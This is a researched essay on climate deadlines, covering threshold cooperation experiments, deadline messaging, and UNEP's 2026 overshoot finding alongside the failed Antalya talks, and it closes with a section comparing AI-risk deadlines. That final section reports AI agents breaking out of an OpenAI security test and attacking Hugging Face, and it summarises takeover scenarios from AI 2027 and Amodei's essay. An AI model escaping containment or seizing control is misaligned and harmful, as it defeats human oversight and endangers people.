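The incentives explain much of this. A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps the other €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each player still has €40 but could lose it all, and ends up with an average of €4 at the highest risk, €20 at a 50 per cent risk and €36 at 10 per cent. Only the highest risk gave groups a clear reason to pay, and half the groups facing that risk still failed.

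Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, designed a game to find out what happens when a group doesn't know exactly how much it must contribute to avoid a loss. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, put them in groups of ten and didn't mention climate change. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

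Without the €15 loss, this would be an ordinary free-rider problem. A cheap chip costs its buyer 10 cents and brings the group 50 cents, but the buyer gets only 5 of those cents. Each player therefore saves money by buying none, even though everyone would do better if everyone bought ten.

The threshold changes this. Suppose nine players buy 15 chips each, and the tenth can do the same for €6. If the tenth player buys none, they save €6, but the group has only 135 chips and falls short of the threshold. The tenth player then loses €15, plus 75 cents in income from the missing chips. A player who trusts the others to buy their share is therefore better off buying too. Economists call this a coordination problem, and it is much easier to solve because players only need to agree on a plan and believe each other. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and announced how many chips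 they would buy, though neither was binding.

With a known threshold of 150, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In both failures, one player bought far fewer chips than promised. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. Another ten groups knew the threshold but faced a loss of anywhere from €10 to €20, and all ten avoided it.

Not knowing the threshold made groups buy fewer chips. In 20 groups, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Sixteen of these groups bought so few that they were certain to lose. The other four had at least an 80 per cent chance of losing, and they lost too. On average, the 20 groups proposed to buy about 167 chips but bought fewer than 80, around half as many as the groups with a known threshold.

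### How much uncertainty cooperation can survive

Two years later, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how wide the range could be before cooperation broke down. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range R chips wide, one more chip reduces the chance of the €15 loss by 1/R. To its buyer it is therefore worth 15/R euros, plus the usual 5 cents. Since an expensive chip costs €1, buying one makes sense for a selfish player only if

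15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1

which means that R can be at most 15.8 chips. They tested ranges on both sides of this line, with ten groups for each.

| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | €15.05, if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | none | 55% |
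| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | none | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results and probably come from the same sessions, so the new evidence is in the middle three. In the 145 to 155 game, the six groups that weren't certain to escape still had at least a 30 per cent chance. This was no longer true when the range was another ten chips wider.

When no one knows where a threshold lies, as with a tipping point at an unknown temperature, each contribution reduces the danger so little that it doesn't seem worthwhile to the person making it.

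In the game, an uncertainty of 7 per cent either side of the middle was enough to make groups fail. The estimated ranges for most climate tipping points are far wider. The comparison is rough, though, because the amount of uncertainty that prevents cooperation depends on the stakes. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, cooperation could in theory survive a range of 158 chips. A country that expected a tipping point to cost it many times more than cutting emissions might therefore cooperate despite a lot of uncertainty. Real countries also differ in wealth and vulnerability, and they negotiate for decades, whereas these students were equals who played for real only once.

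The games help explain why a temperature limit has not produced cooperation as the 150-chip threshold did. The students cooperated when they knew where the threshold was and missing it brought an automatic penalty. Exceeding the 1.5°C limit brings no automatic penalty. Crossing an ice sheet's tipping point does, but nobody knows where that point is. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that treaties need penalties of their own, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

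An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. In a separate experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg compared purely "gradual" climate change with "dangerous" climate change, which has a threshold at an unknown point. Players contributed more when there was a threshold, but not enough to be safe from crossing it.

### Knowing the date

A climate deadline also sets when people have to act. Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues (2018), in *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, studied timing with a computer model in which strategies spread if they earned more than others. In versions where the loss could occur only in the last round and enough payments could almost remove the risk, the winning strategy was to wait and pay just before the end. If losses could occur repeatedly or at an unknown time, it was better to pay early.

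No people took part, so this is weaker evidence than the games. But it suggests that one drawback of a date everyone knows and believes is that people can work out how long they can safely wait. In the model, players can contribute everything in the last round. Countries can't replace their power stations in the last year before a carbon budget runs out, so waiting is a much worse strategy for them.

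People who fall behind may also give up. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes another game, in which groups did better when players could share how they felt and what they expected. Committed free riders ignored these messages, but the messages helped cooperative players keep going after the group had fallen short of what it needed.

### Testing the "12 years" message

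Few experiments, even in 2025 and 2026, have varied the deadline in a climate message and measured the effect. The most direct test is by Patrice Kohl and colleagues, who gave some participants a news article with the "12 years" deadline and others an article rejecting it. More than 1,000 people from an online panel took part, according to the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*.

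Compared with a control group, readers of the deadline article saw climate change as a greater threat and more strongly supported making it a government priority. They were also more confident that their own actions and collective action could help, although critics of the slogan had expected despair. The article rejecting the deadline increased this confidence too, so a message may not need a deadline to have that effect.

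London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change* summarises research by David Faro and Özlem Tetik on two ways of wording the same deadline. Of the media headlines they examined, 93 per cent gave a date, such as "by 2030", rather than the time left. In a field test with about 20,000 online news readers, half saw a headline predicting drought by 2030 and half saw one predicting it within seven years. The "seven years" headline attracted 25 per cent more engagement. If 4 in 100 people had clicked on the "2030" headline, for example, 5 in 100 would have clicked on the other.

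In another of their experiments, people were more likely to donate to protect an endangered species when they read how much time it had left. So the "12 years" headlines used the more effective wording, at least for getting attention. But both groups in the field test read about the same deadline, so the test can't show whether a deadline works better than no deadline. Clicking on an article also takes almost no effort.

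### Urgency, emergencies and tipping points

Messages that stress urgency in general have had less success. In *Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support*, Rinscheid and Fesenfeld (2021) report experiments with 9,911 eligible voters in Germany and the United States, in which stressing urgency was not enough to win support for strict climate policies. Rinscheid explains in Scimex's *The urgency of the climate crisis is not convincing us* that politicians seemed to avoid such policies for fear of a backlash, and that stressing urgency had looked like a possible way to win citizens over.

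Stronger words don't seem to help either. Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, showed Americans news posts that used "climate emergency", "climate crisis" or "climate change". The wording didn't change how people felt about the problem or what they wanted done, but "climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible. Goldwert and colleagues (2024) tested ten terms on about 6,000 people in 63 countries, and none made people more willing to act.

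Tipping points add a physical reason for urgency. Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024), in *Missing the (tipping) point*, gave 851 Norwegians a text about either tipping points or climate change in general. The tipping-point text increased concern by a very small 0.14 standard deviations (range zero to 0.27), and the general text had no measurable effect. Only 13 per cent of participants could give a correct example or feature of a tipping point beforehand, and Nadeau and colleagues suspect that people didn't learn much from a few minutes of reading.

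Formanski and colleagues (2022), whose experiment Nadeau and colleagues compare with their own, found no effect on concern. Their 381 participants, mostly in Germany, saw a forecast of steady warming, a forecast of abrupt warming after tipping points, a short text with no forecast, or nothing. The abrupt forecast made people think sudden changes were more likely, but it didn't make climate change seem more dangerous or harder to control. People who saw either forecast offered environmental groups about €7 more, out of a possible €50 voucher, than people who saw nothing, and the steady forecast worked as well as the abrupt one.

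A threshold may work better when people can see it in familiar data. Technology Networks reports an experiment, with Rachit Dubey as senior author, that showed people the same temperature record as either a gradual trend or a binary outcome. Those who saw the gradual version perceived a 12 per cent smaller impact and cared less. This suggests that clear contrasts help people notice slow change, but noticing change is different from believing that time is about to run out.

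### Concern is easier to change than behaviour

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024), the largest comparison of climate messages, tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. None used a deadline, but one tried to provoke negative emotions with alarming facts about climate change, and another tried to make the problem feel less distant.

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Change |
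|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer | +2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | +2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Provoking negative emotions | +12.1% |
| Effort on a task that paid for tree planting | None | no increase |

The task was to check numbers, which was dull, and researchers funded a real tree for each completed page. Several interventions made people complete fewer pages. So alarming content may spread well on social media without making people do more, and someone who judged a slogan by how often people repeat it would overestimate its effect.

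A newer experiment found a similar gap. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents a factual climate report, an AI-generated letter from an unnamed person in the future, or one written as if by their own future child. Both kinds of letter made parents feel more for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or donations to an environmental charity.

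### Do deadlines cause fatalism?

Critics of deadlines worry that people who hear that time is nearly up will stop trying. Bellamy (2023), in *Public perceptions of climate tipping points*, found some support for this in a survey of 1,773 Britons: 28.8 per cent expected humanity to respond effectively to climate change in general, but only 20.0 per cent expected this for tipping points. He also cites a 2011 study of 287 people at the University of East Anglia, in which tipping points prompted talk of helplessness and social collapse.

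But majorities in Bellamy's survey still supported all six types of response he asked about, from energy efficiency (82.8 per cent) to solar geoengineering (56.2 per cent), so people can doubt that humanity will succeed and still want it to try. In the experiments, Formanski and colleagues found no loss of confidence after warnings about tipping points, and Kohl's team found that confidence rose after the "12 years" article.

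Distress about climate change is common, especially among the young. *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change* (Hickman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59 per cent were very or extremely worried about climate change, 56 per cent agreed that humanity is doomed, and more than 45 per cent said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 16,000 Americans of the same ages. They found that 58 per cent were very or extremely worried and 38 per cent said it harmed their daily lives.

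The surveys can't show how much of this is due to deadlines, because neither compared people who had heard a deadline with people who hadn't. Hickman and colleagues found that distress was higher among those who thought their government was failing to respond, and young people can reach that view without hearing a deadline. Still, young people who think humanity is doomed probably didn't get that idea from the IPCC's central projections, and deadline slogans are one plausible source. An experiment that exposes people to one article for a few minutes can't rule out harm from hearing such slogans throughout childhood.

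### What happened in politics after 2018

Concern about climate change rose after the "12 years" headlines. In an October 2019 survey reported in *British Public Perceptions of Climate Risk, Adaptation Options and Resilience (RESiL RISK)* (Steentjes and Demski, 2020), climate change ranked second only to Brexit among the issues people in Britain thought most important. The researcher who led the project called the rise in concern the biggest shift in British opinion on the subject in recent years. But the preceding year also brought school strikes, road blockades by Extinction Rebellion and record summer heat, and one survey can't separate their effects from that of the headlines.

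There is better evidence that the strikes themselves mattered. Fabel and colleagues used mobile-phone data in *The Power of Youth* (2022) to estimate how many people joined the protests in different parts of Germany, and found that the Green Party gained more votes where more people took part. They think children influenced their parents, and that local newspapers and Green politicians gave more attention to the climate. Many strikers used the "12 years" slogan, but nobody knows how many would have stayed in school without it.

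Climate emergency declarations are the political response closest to the language of deadlines. The British parliament declared an emergency on 1 May 2019, after Extinction Rebellion disrupted London for two weeks. The European Parliament followed that November, but neither declaration required anyone to cut emissions.

The slogan probably had less to do with net-zero laws, which do bind governments. Sweden passed its law in 2017, before the IPCC's report came out. In April 2018, Britain's government said it would ask its climate advisers to review the country's long-term target once the report was published. It asked them a week after publication, before the school strikes had reached Britain. The advisers recommended net zero by 2050, and parliament made it law in June 2019. That date is close to when the IPCC's 1.5°C pathways reach net zero, so the report clearly influenced the law. The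 protests may have made it easier to pass.

Germany provides the clearest case of a carbon budget changing policy. In 2021 its constitutional court ruled that its climate law was partly unconstitutional. The law allowed so much CO2 before 2030 that emissions would use up most of Germany's estimated share of the remaining budget, leaving younger people to face drastic cuts and restrictions on their freedom afterwards. The government responded by moving its net-zero date from 2050 to 2045 and setting a stricter target for 2030. The budget worked somewhat like the threshold in the games, because a court could impose a consequence for ignoring it whether or not the public felt alarmed.

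Public support for such laws can persist even when fewer people worry about climate change. Polling by More in Common found that the share of Britons worried about climate change had fallen eight percentage points since April of the previous year, to about three in five. Even so, 64 per cent wanted the government to keep or increase its pace towards net zero, and 36 per cent wanted it to slow down or abandon the target.

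### Who responds, and in what way

Climate messages mostly affect people who already accept the problem. In the 63-country study, the effects were largely limited to people who weren't sceptical about climate change. Among the Norwegians who read about tipping points, the biggest change was from being concerned to being very concerned. Formanski and colleagues' participants were already so worried that a warning could hardly have worried them more. This limits how far a deadline can widen a political coalition, though a deadline might still help mobilise people already in it.

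None of these experiments followed people past a deadline they had believed in, so none can test the loss of trust that Kopp warns about in Mother Jones' *Why Describing Climate Shifts as “Tipping Points” May Backfire*. The small drop in credibility from the phrase "climate emergency" hints at such a loss, but that drop came from wording alone.

The measured benefits of deadline messages are specific. Members of an online panel who had just read about the "12 years" saw climate change as a greater threat and wanted the government to give it higher priority. News readers clicked more often, and donors were more likely to give, when a headline or appeal stated the time left instead of the date. Students paid enough to avoid a shared loss when they knew almost exactly how much was needed and that they would be fined if they fell short. No experiment has yet shown that a climate deadline changes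 how people vote, makes them accept costly policies or reduces emissions.

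## What changed once exceeding 1.5°C became unavoidable

In 2024 UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that holding warming to 1.5°C was "still just about possible", according to *UNEP Avoids SRM in Report on "Inevitable" Overshoot of 1.5°C*, an article on SRM360, a website about solar geoengineering. On 2 September 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) declared that it was no longer possible. The months since then are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a climate deadline expires.

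### From "just about possible" to "unavoidable"

In February 2025 two studies in *Nature Climate Change* concluded that the planet had probably already entered the 20-year period whose average temperature will exceed 1.5°C, according to Eos. That November the UN Environment Programme published its annual Emissions Gap Report, which compares countries' pledges with the cuts the Paris goals require. Its lead author, Anne Olhoff, said that deep cuts could delay the overshoot, "but we can no longer totally avoid it", as reported by Dawn. By May 2026 climate modellers had a new set of scenarios. *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026), from the European research network JPI Climate, put the lowest peak in them at around 1.7°C, with a 50 per cent chance, and none of them settles at 1.5°C without exceeding it first.

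UNEP's September report, *Limiting Overshoot*, was the first in which a UN agency said "unambiguously" that warming will cross 1.5°C in the next few years, according to Andy Reisinger, who led its chapter on cutting emissions. His comment appears in Science Media Centre's *Our ‘best remaining’ climate strategy*.

Anderson reports that UNEP found only one path that stays within the remaining carbon budget of 130 billion tonnes, in which global CO2 emissions fall steadily from 2025 to zero by 2031. That path is still physically possible, but UNEP judged that societies can't follow it. "Unavoidable" therefore meant that it was too late to decide to prevent the overshoot, even though human-induced warming was still slightly below 1.4°C and would take a few more years to reach the agreed limit.

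UNEP's Emissions Gap Report 2026, subtitled *The Point of Return*, followed on 21 October. According to the Mail & Guardian, UNEP concluded that the world had lost the chance of meeting the 1.5°C goal with "no or limited" overshoot, meaning overshoot of no more than 0.1°C. Its best remaining path peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century, with a 66 per cent chance of keeping the peak within this range and about a 50 per cent chance of bringing warming back to 1.5°C or below by 2100.

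To follow this path, the world would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions from their 2025 level by 18 per cent by 2030, 45 per cent by 2035 and 69 per cent by 2040. That means cutting emissions by about 4 per cent a year until 2030, nearly 8 per cent a year from 2030 to 2035 and 11 per cent a year from 2035 to 2040. Countries' current pledges, if fully implemented, would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035, at most a third of the cut required.

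### Antalya

Governments had their first chance to respond together at COP31, the annual UN climate conference, held in Antalya in November. Turkey, which hosted the conference, and Australia, which led the negotiations, proposed two overarching decisions, known together as the Antalya Pact. According to Down To Earth, the final draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal but acknowledged that temperatures would probably exceed it in the coming years. It also set an ambition to capture CO2 on the scale of billions of tonnes by 2035 and welcomed carbon removal as a complement to emissions cuts.

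The draft didn't mention fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected, and the conference ended on 22 November, almost 50 hours late, without adopting either decision. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* explains that the central dispute was whether to repeat a 2023 commitment to move away from fossil fuels. The sentence about overshoot doesn't seem to be why the text failed.

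People disagree about who was to blame for the Antalya pact's collapse. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, accuse the EU of threatening to walk out unless it got its wording on fossil fuels. They say many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite finding it weak on finance. The head of Greenpeace's delegation said that objectors had "stopped a bad deal", though he also called leaving without a deal a failure.

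The EU complained that the draft did not meet the need to keep 1.5°C "within reach", less than three months after UNEP had said that exceeding it was unavoidable. The phrase can still be accurate if it now means returning to 1.5°C, but for most of the decade after Paris people used it to mean staying below that level. The two sides in Antalya could both use the phrase without agreeing on what it required, and because the pact failed, governments have no joint statement that clarifies this.

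### A deadline that moved to 2100

In 2019 Asayama and colleagues predicted that policymakers who were about to miss the 1.5°C deadline would extend it by allowing overshoot. Oliver Geden, a German political scientist, had given a similar warning before the Paris conference. In *Climate advisers must maintain integrity* (2015), he complained that scientific advisers kept telling politicians that time was running out but they could still succeed if they acted now. Emissions kept rising, and modellers kept the target feasible in their models by assuming that people would later remove huge amounts of CO2 from the air. Geden thought this spared politicians from admitting failure.

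The IPCC's 2018 report already grouped pathways that exceeded 1.5°C by up to 0.1°C with those that never did. In 2025, UNEP presented a scenario in which warming rose to about 1.8°C before falling back, and a similar path is now the most ambitious available. The date for judging success has moved from around 2030, when warming is expected to reach the limit, to 2100. According to Argus Media's *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in 'next few years'* (2026), UNEP says the challenge has shifted "from avoiding overshoot to navigating it" but still calls 1.5°C the "central benchmark for climate ambition".

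The prediction wasn't very risky, since modellers were already using overshoot when Asayama and colleagues made it. It also doesn't account for one feature of 2026, which is that UNEP has announced that the time was up, something Geden complained advisers would never do. UNEP also wrote that the overshoot path is "by no means an acceptable or preferred pathway". So far scientists and UN officials have extended the deadline, and governments have not managed to agree on a sentence about it.

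It is also harder to tell whether the new deadline has been missed, because "as small and short as possible" contains no number. Debra Roberts, a lead author of the September report, came closest to giving one when she called 1.8°C "the kind of maximum". She doubts that measures to lower temperatures would still work beyond that point. Wildfires would release carbon from the forests that were meant to store it, drought would reduce hydropower, and warmer wetlands would give off more methane.

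Five more years of current emissions would add about 0.1°C, so a world that started the same cuts in 2031 would peak at roughly 1.8 to 1.9°C. Officials still warned of a closing window after the window for staying below 1.5°C had closed. After the talks in Antalya, Guterres warned that the window for a small and short overshoot was "rapidly closing", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief voices disappointment at COP31 outcome* (2026).

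### What it would take to come back

Returning to 1.5°C requires removing more CO2 than people emit, which WRI's *UNEP Report Warns World is Soon to Exceed 1.5°C* (2026) calls "net-negative emissions". UNEP's October path needs about 320 billion tonnes of removal over the century, all of it stored permanently. That is eight years of global CO2 emissions at the 2024 rate. At the £200 per tonne Myles Allen assumed when he wrote to the school strikers in 2019, this removal would cost £64 trillion.

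At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, removing 320 billion tonnes lowers the temperature by only about 0.14°C, which doesn't seem enough to get from 1.7 or 1.8°C back to 1.5°C. Methane cuts, which lower the temperature without any removal, probably explain part of the difference. The rest probably comes from comparing figures with different odds. The world has a 66 per cent chance of not exceeding the peak figure, so the central estimate of the peak must be lower, while the chance of returning to 1.5°C is only about 50 per cent.

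UNEP found that a decade of warming at the current rate could take 50 years to reverse, even on optimistic assumptions. Human-induced warming has been rising by 0.27°C per decade, so it would fall by only about 0.05°C per decade. Sam Dean, a climate scientist in New Zealand who was not an author of the report, describes its scenario with a 1.7°C peak as an overshoot of 70 years. A slow system such as an ice sheet may tolerate briefly exceeding its threshold, but it is not clear that 70 years is brief enough. An overshoot that long would also mean that many bridges and sewers designed today spend most of their working lives above 1.5°C of warming.

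The most familiar method of removal is planting trees. UNEP calculates that if fossil fuel emissions and deforestation both stopped today, lowering the temperature by a tenth of a degree would take 100 years of dedicated planting and better forest management. Newer methods include machines that filter CO2 from the air and power stations that burn crops and bury the CO2, but these would have to grow enormously. UNEP thinks even optimistic growth is unlikely to reverse warming by more than "a few tenths of a degree this century", and the October path requires nearly all of that reversal.

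Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues had set out the reasons for doubt in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (*Nature*, 2024). The climate may respond to CO2 more strongly than the central estimate suggests. A world that planned to peak at 1.7°C could then end up well above that and still warming, and guarding against this would require the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes more CO2 than planned. They also doubted that people could build removal on that scale, given its cost and its demands on land and energy. They concluded that nobody can be confident of bringing temperatures down within the time that current plans assume.

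They still saw value in trying to bring temperatures back down, because this would limit long-term sea-level rise and ice loss better than holding them stable. But a town deciding how high to build its sea wall can't count on a reversal many decades away. Some losses, such as extinctions, would also outlast the overshoot.

### Solar geoengineering as borrowed time

If removal is slow and uncertain, reflecting sunlight can look like another way to extend the deadline. In the usual proposal, aircraft would spread fine particles in the stratosphere to lower peak temperatures while people cut emissions and removed CO2. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two but the CO2 stays in the air, so someone would have to keep spraying until enough CO2 had been removed. If they stopped early, the masked warming would return within years, far faster than it would have occurred without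 the spraying.

*Engineering climate debt* (Asayama and Hulme, 2019) compares this plan to subprime mortgage lending. Overshoot builds up a CO2 debt, and geoengineering makes that debt easier to live with, but the people who have to repay it had no say in the borrowing.

How long geoengineering would have to continue depends on how far emissions fall. On UNEP's October path, a government that wanted to hold the temperature at 1.5°C throughout would have to mask up to 0.3°C of warming for about 70 years. If the world followed current policies to 2.8°C, it would have to mask 1.3°C, and reversing that warming alone would take about 240 years at UNEP's optimistic pace. The case for using geoengineering to shave a temperature peak is therefore strongest if the world has already made most of the necessary emissions cuts. Geoengineering would also break the link between temperature and CO2 that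 made the limit useful. The temperature could stay at 1.5°C even if the world had emitted several times its carbon budget and the oceans were still becoming more acidic.

UNEP left solar geoengineering out of *Limiting Overshoot*. In a working paper that May, it had concluded that the evidence does not support the technology as a viable climate solution, though it also called for more research. Janos Pasztor, who used to run an initiative on governing such technologies, replied that nobody proposes it as a solution, only as a supplement to cutting emissions and removing CO2. Michael Thompson of the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering said that leaving an option out of an assessment also affects how it develops.

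Thompson has a point. UNEP told governments that the peak must be as low as possible and that carbon removal can reverse only a few tenths of a degree. Some governments will draw their own conclusions about what else could limit warming, and an assessment of the risks would help them judge better. The IPCC plans to include one in its next set of reports, due by 2029.

### Surrender, apathy or a goal approached from above

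When UNEP released the October report, Guterres said, "Overshoot is not surrender" (The Brussels Times, *‘Overshoot is not surrender’*). Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, said that the chance of holding warming below 1.5°C "is now gone" but that this "does not mean that we are giving up on Paris" (Scripps News, *UN report calls out US emissions*). In September she had told reporters that 1.5°C was still the goal and that the world now had to approach it "from above" (PBS).

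Journalists sometimes left out the second half of the message. The Irish Times' *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026) portrayed UN environment chiefs as conceding defeat. UNEP had called its October report *The Point of Return*, and the Brussels Times suggested that "a point of no return" would be more accurate. Some scientists had given up on the limit much earlier. James Hansen told reporters in November 2023 that it was "deader than a doornail".

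Hansen was right that warming could no longer be kept below 1.5°C. Warming has about an even chance of coming back down to 1.5°C on the best path UNEP could find, and a much lower chance on the path the world is following. People who disagree about whether the target is dead are often talking about different targets, one a ceiling and the other a level to return to, and UNEP has made this harder to see by using the same number for both.

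The sharpest criticism came from people who want faster cuts. On the day the September report came out, Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) quoted Bill Hare, the research group's head and a former IPCC lead author. He thought UNEP described the problem well but did "a poor job of showing us that there is a way out". The report mentioned phasing out fossil fuels only once, in passing, and gave little space to studies in which governments make the greatest possible effort, halt warming by mid-century and bring it well below 1.5°C by 2100.

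Hare's worry about motivation is untested. The October report partly addresses his complaint about content by listing what the lowest path requires, including tripling renewable electricity capacity by 2035, cutting coal-fired power by at least 75 per cent by the same year and having almost no coal power by 2040. But Hare's goal of "well below 1.5°C" depends on more optimistic assumptions than UNEP was willing to make, because UNEP thinks carbon removal can reverse only a few tenths of a degree of warming.

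Some governments in Antalya turned down a text because it was too weak on fossil fuels, which doesn't look much like apathy on their part. The meeting doesn't look like a new burst of effort either. The United States, which had left the Paris Agreement in January, attached a statement to the October report saying that it "does not endorse or agree with" the analysis. Three months is too short to see any effect on emissions, and most of the governments involved held the same positions before the deadline expired.

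### What the limit achieved while it stood

A missed target can still have done some good. One obvious way to check is to compare UNEP's warming projections over time, since they began before the Paris Agreement. The table gives projected warming by the end of the century from selected editions of the Emissions Gap Report. In recent editions, each figure is the level that warming has about a 66 per cent chance of staying below.

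| Edition | If current policies continue | If countries also meet their pledges | If they also reach net zero as promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | 3–3.5°C | – |
| 2019 | 3.5°C | 3.0–3.2°C | – |
| 2021 | 2.8°C | 2.6–2.7°C | 2.2°C |
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C | 1.9°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 1.9°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C | 2.1°C |

The September report gave lower figures: 2.6°C under current policies and about 1.8°C if every pledge and net-zero promise is kept. It may have used central estimates, which would be lower than figures that warming has a 66 per cent chance of staying below.

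Since 2015, the warming projected from pledges has fallen by between 0.4 and 0.9°C, which is a large change given that the two Paris limits are only half a degree apart. The year-to-year movements mean much less. Between 2021 and 2025, the projection for current policies rose by 0.3°C and came down again, but the policies themselves are unlikely to have worsened and then improved by that much.

In UNEP's 2025 Emissions Gap Report, the warming projected from countries' pledges was 0.3°C lower than a year earlier. *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025*, from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, attributes 0.1°C of that drop to changes in method. UNEP expected the coming American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1°C. New pledges by all other countries combined therefore lowered the projection by about 0.1°C.

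In 2026 the projection went back up to 2.6°C. Olhoff gave two reasons in Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*: the American withdrawal had taken effect, and UNEP had revised its record of past emissions upwards. UNEP's calculations now replaced the American pledge with current American policies. This also narrowed the gap between what countries promise and what they are doing, from between 0.3 and 0.5°C to 0.2°C, though UNEP found little sign that policies had caught up with promises.

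The fall since 2015 is too big to come only from accounting changes, but it's hard to say how much of it the 1.5°C limit caused. Solar capacity has grown seven times faster than in UNEP's 2015 scenarios, and renewable capacity as a whole three times faster. German subsidies and Chinese factories were making solar panels cheaper years before Paris, and a country may buy cheap panels without caring about any temperature limit. But governments that took the limit seriously bought more panels earlier, which helped make them cheap for everyone else.

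UNEP's review of more than 220 policy evaluations shows that policies cut emissions. Electricity policies reduced them by an average of 9 per cent compared with what would otherwise have happened, and carbon taxes and trading schemes by 5 to 13 per cent. These studies compare places or periods with and without a policy. Nobody can measure the effect of the 1.5°C limit this way, because nearly every country signed the Paris Agreement at once, and it also contains the 2°C limit and a cycle of reviews that might have had much the same effect without 1.5°C.

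The last column of the table shows the influence of the 1.5°C limit most clearly. Hardly any country had promised net zero in 2015. Many have since, and the IPCC's report on 1.5°C influenced some of them, including Britain. If governments keep these promises, warming reaches 2.1°C instead of 2.6°C. Most of that half degree depends on what they do between now and mid-century. Global emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, about the same as the year before. Mexico is the only G20 country whose latest plan strengthens its 2030 target.

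## Deadline claims about AI risk, and how far the climate comparison holds

The climate talks in Antalya ended without a deal on 22 November 2026. The next day, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, António Guterres urged governments to develop a worldwide framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Several climate deadlines have already expired, but most of the dates people have given for AI are still in the future, so there is much less of a record to judge them by.

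### The dates people have given

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional AI company whose systems overtake the best human programmers in early 2027 and then do most of the work of improving AI. In October 2027 a small committee learns that the newest system may be pursuing goals of its own and has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending the company slows down and people survive, but in the other it races on and AI has killed almost everyone by 2030. Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for such a breakthrough, but their median estimates were later.

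That September, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what people must not do with AI or let it do, and on how to enforce these bans. It urged them to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Kokotajlo, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the climate scientist Jean Jouzel, a former vice-chair of the IPCC.

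By early December 2026 governments had not reached such an agreement, and they were almost certain to miss the date. The closest they came was a statement by 22 leaders in September, described in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The statement proposed exploring a UN institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds, but it didn't specify the thresholds and was not binding. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. In November seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a further call launched in Paris. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions.

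One of the campaign's example red lines is a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control. The UN has discussed such weapons since 2013. On 21 November 2026, 128 states agreed only to work towards an accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The agreement also missed Guterres's earlier deadline (Mills, *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, 2026). The next UN-wide dialogue on governing AI is in May 2027.

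After a closed briefing with members of the US Congress in September 2026, Hinton said lawmakers had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Two months earlier, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton called the incident a "little Chernobyl".

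Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, responded to the same incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to slow the improvement of AI, but not halt it. He thought that if this gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, they could use the time to make a disaster much less likely.

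| Who and when | Claim | Kind of deadline | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | People must slow down before AI takes over AI research | Decision window, tied to a threshold | Autumn 2027 |
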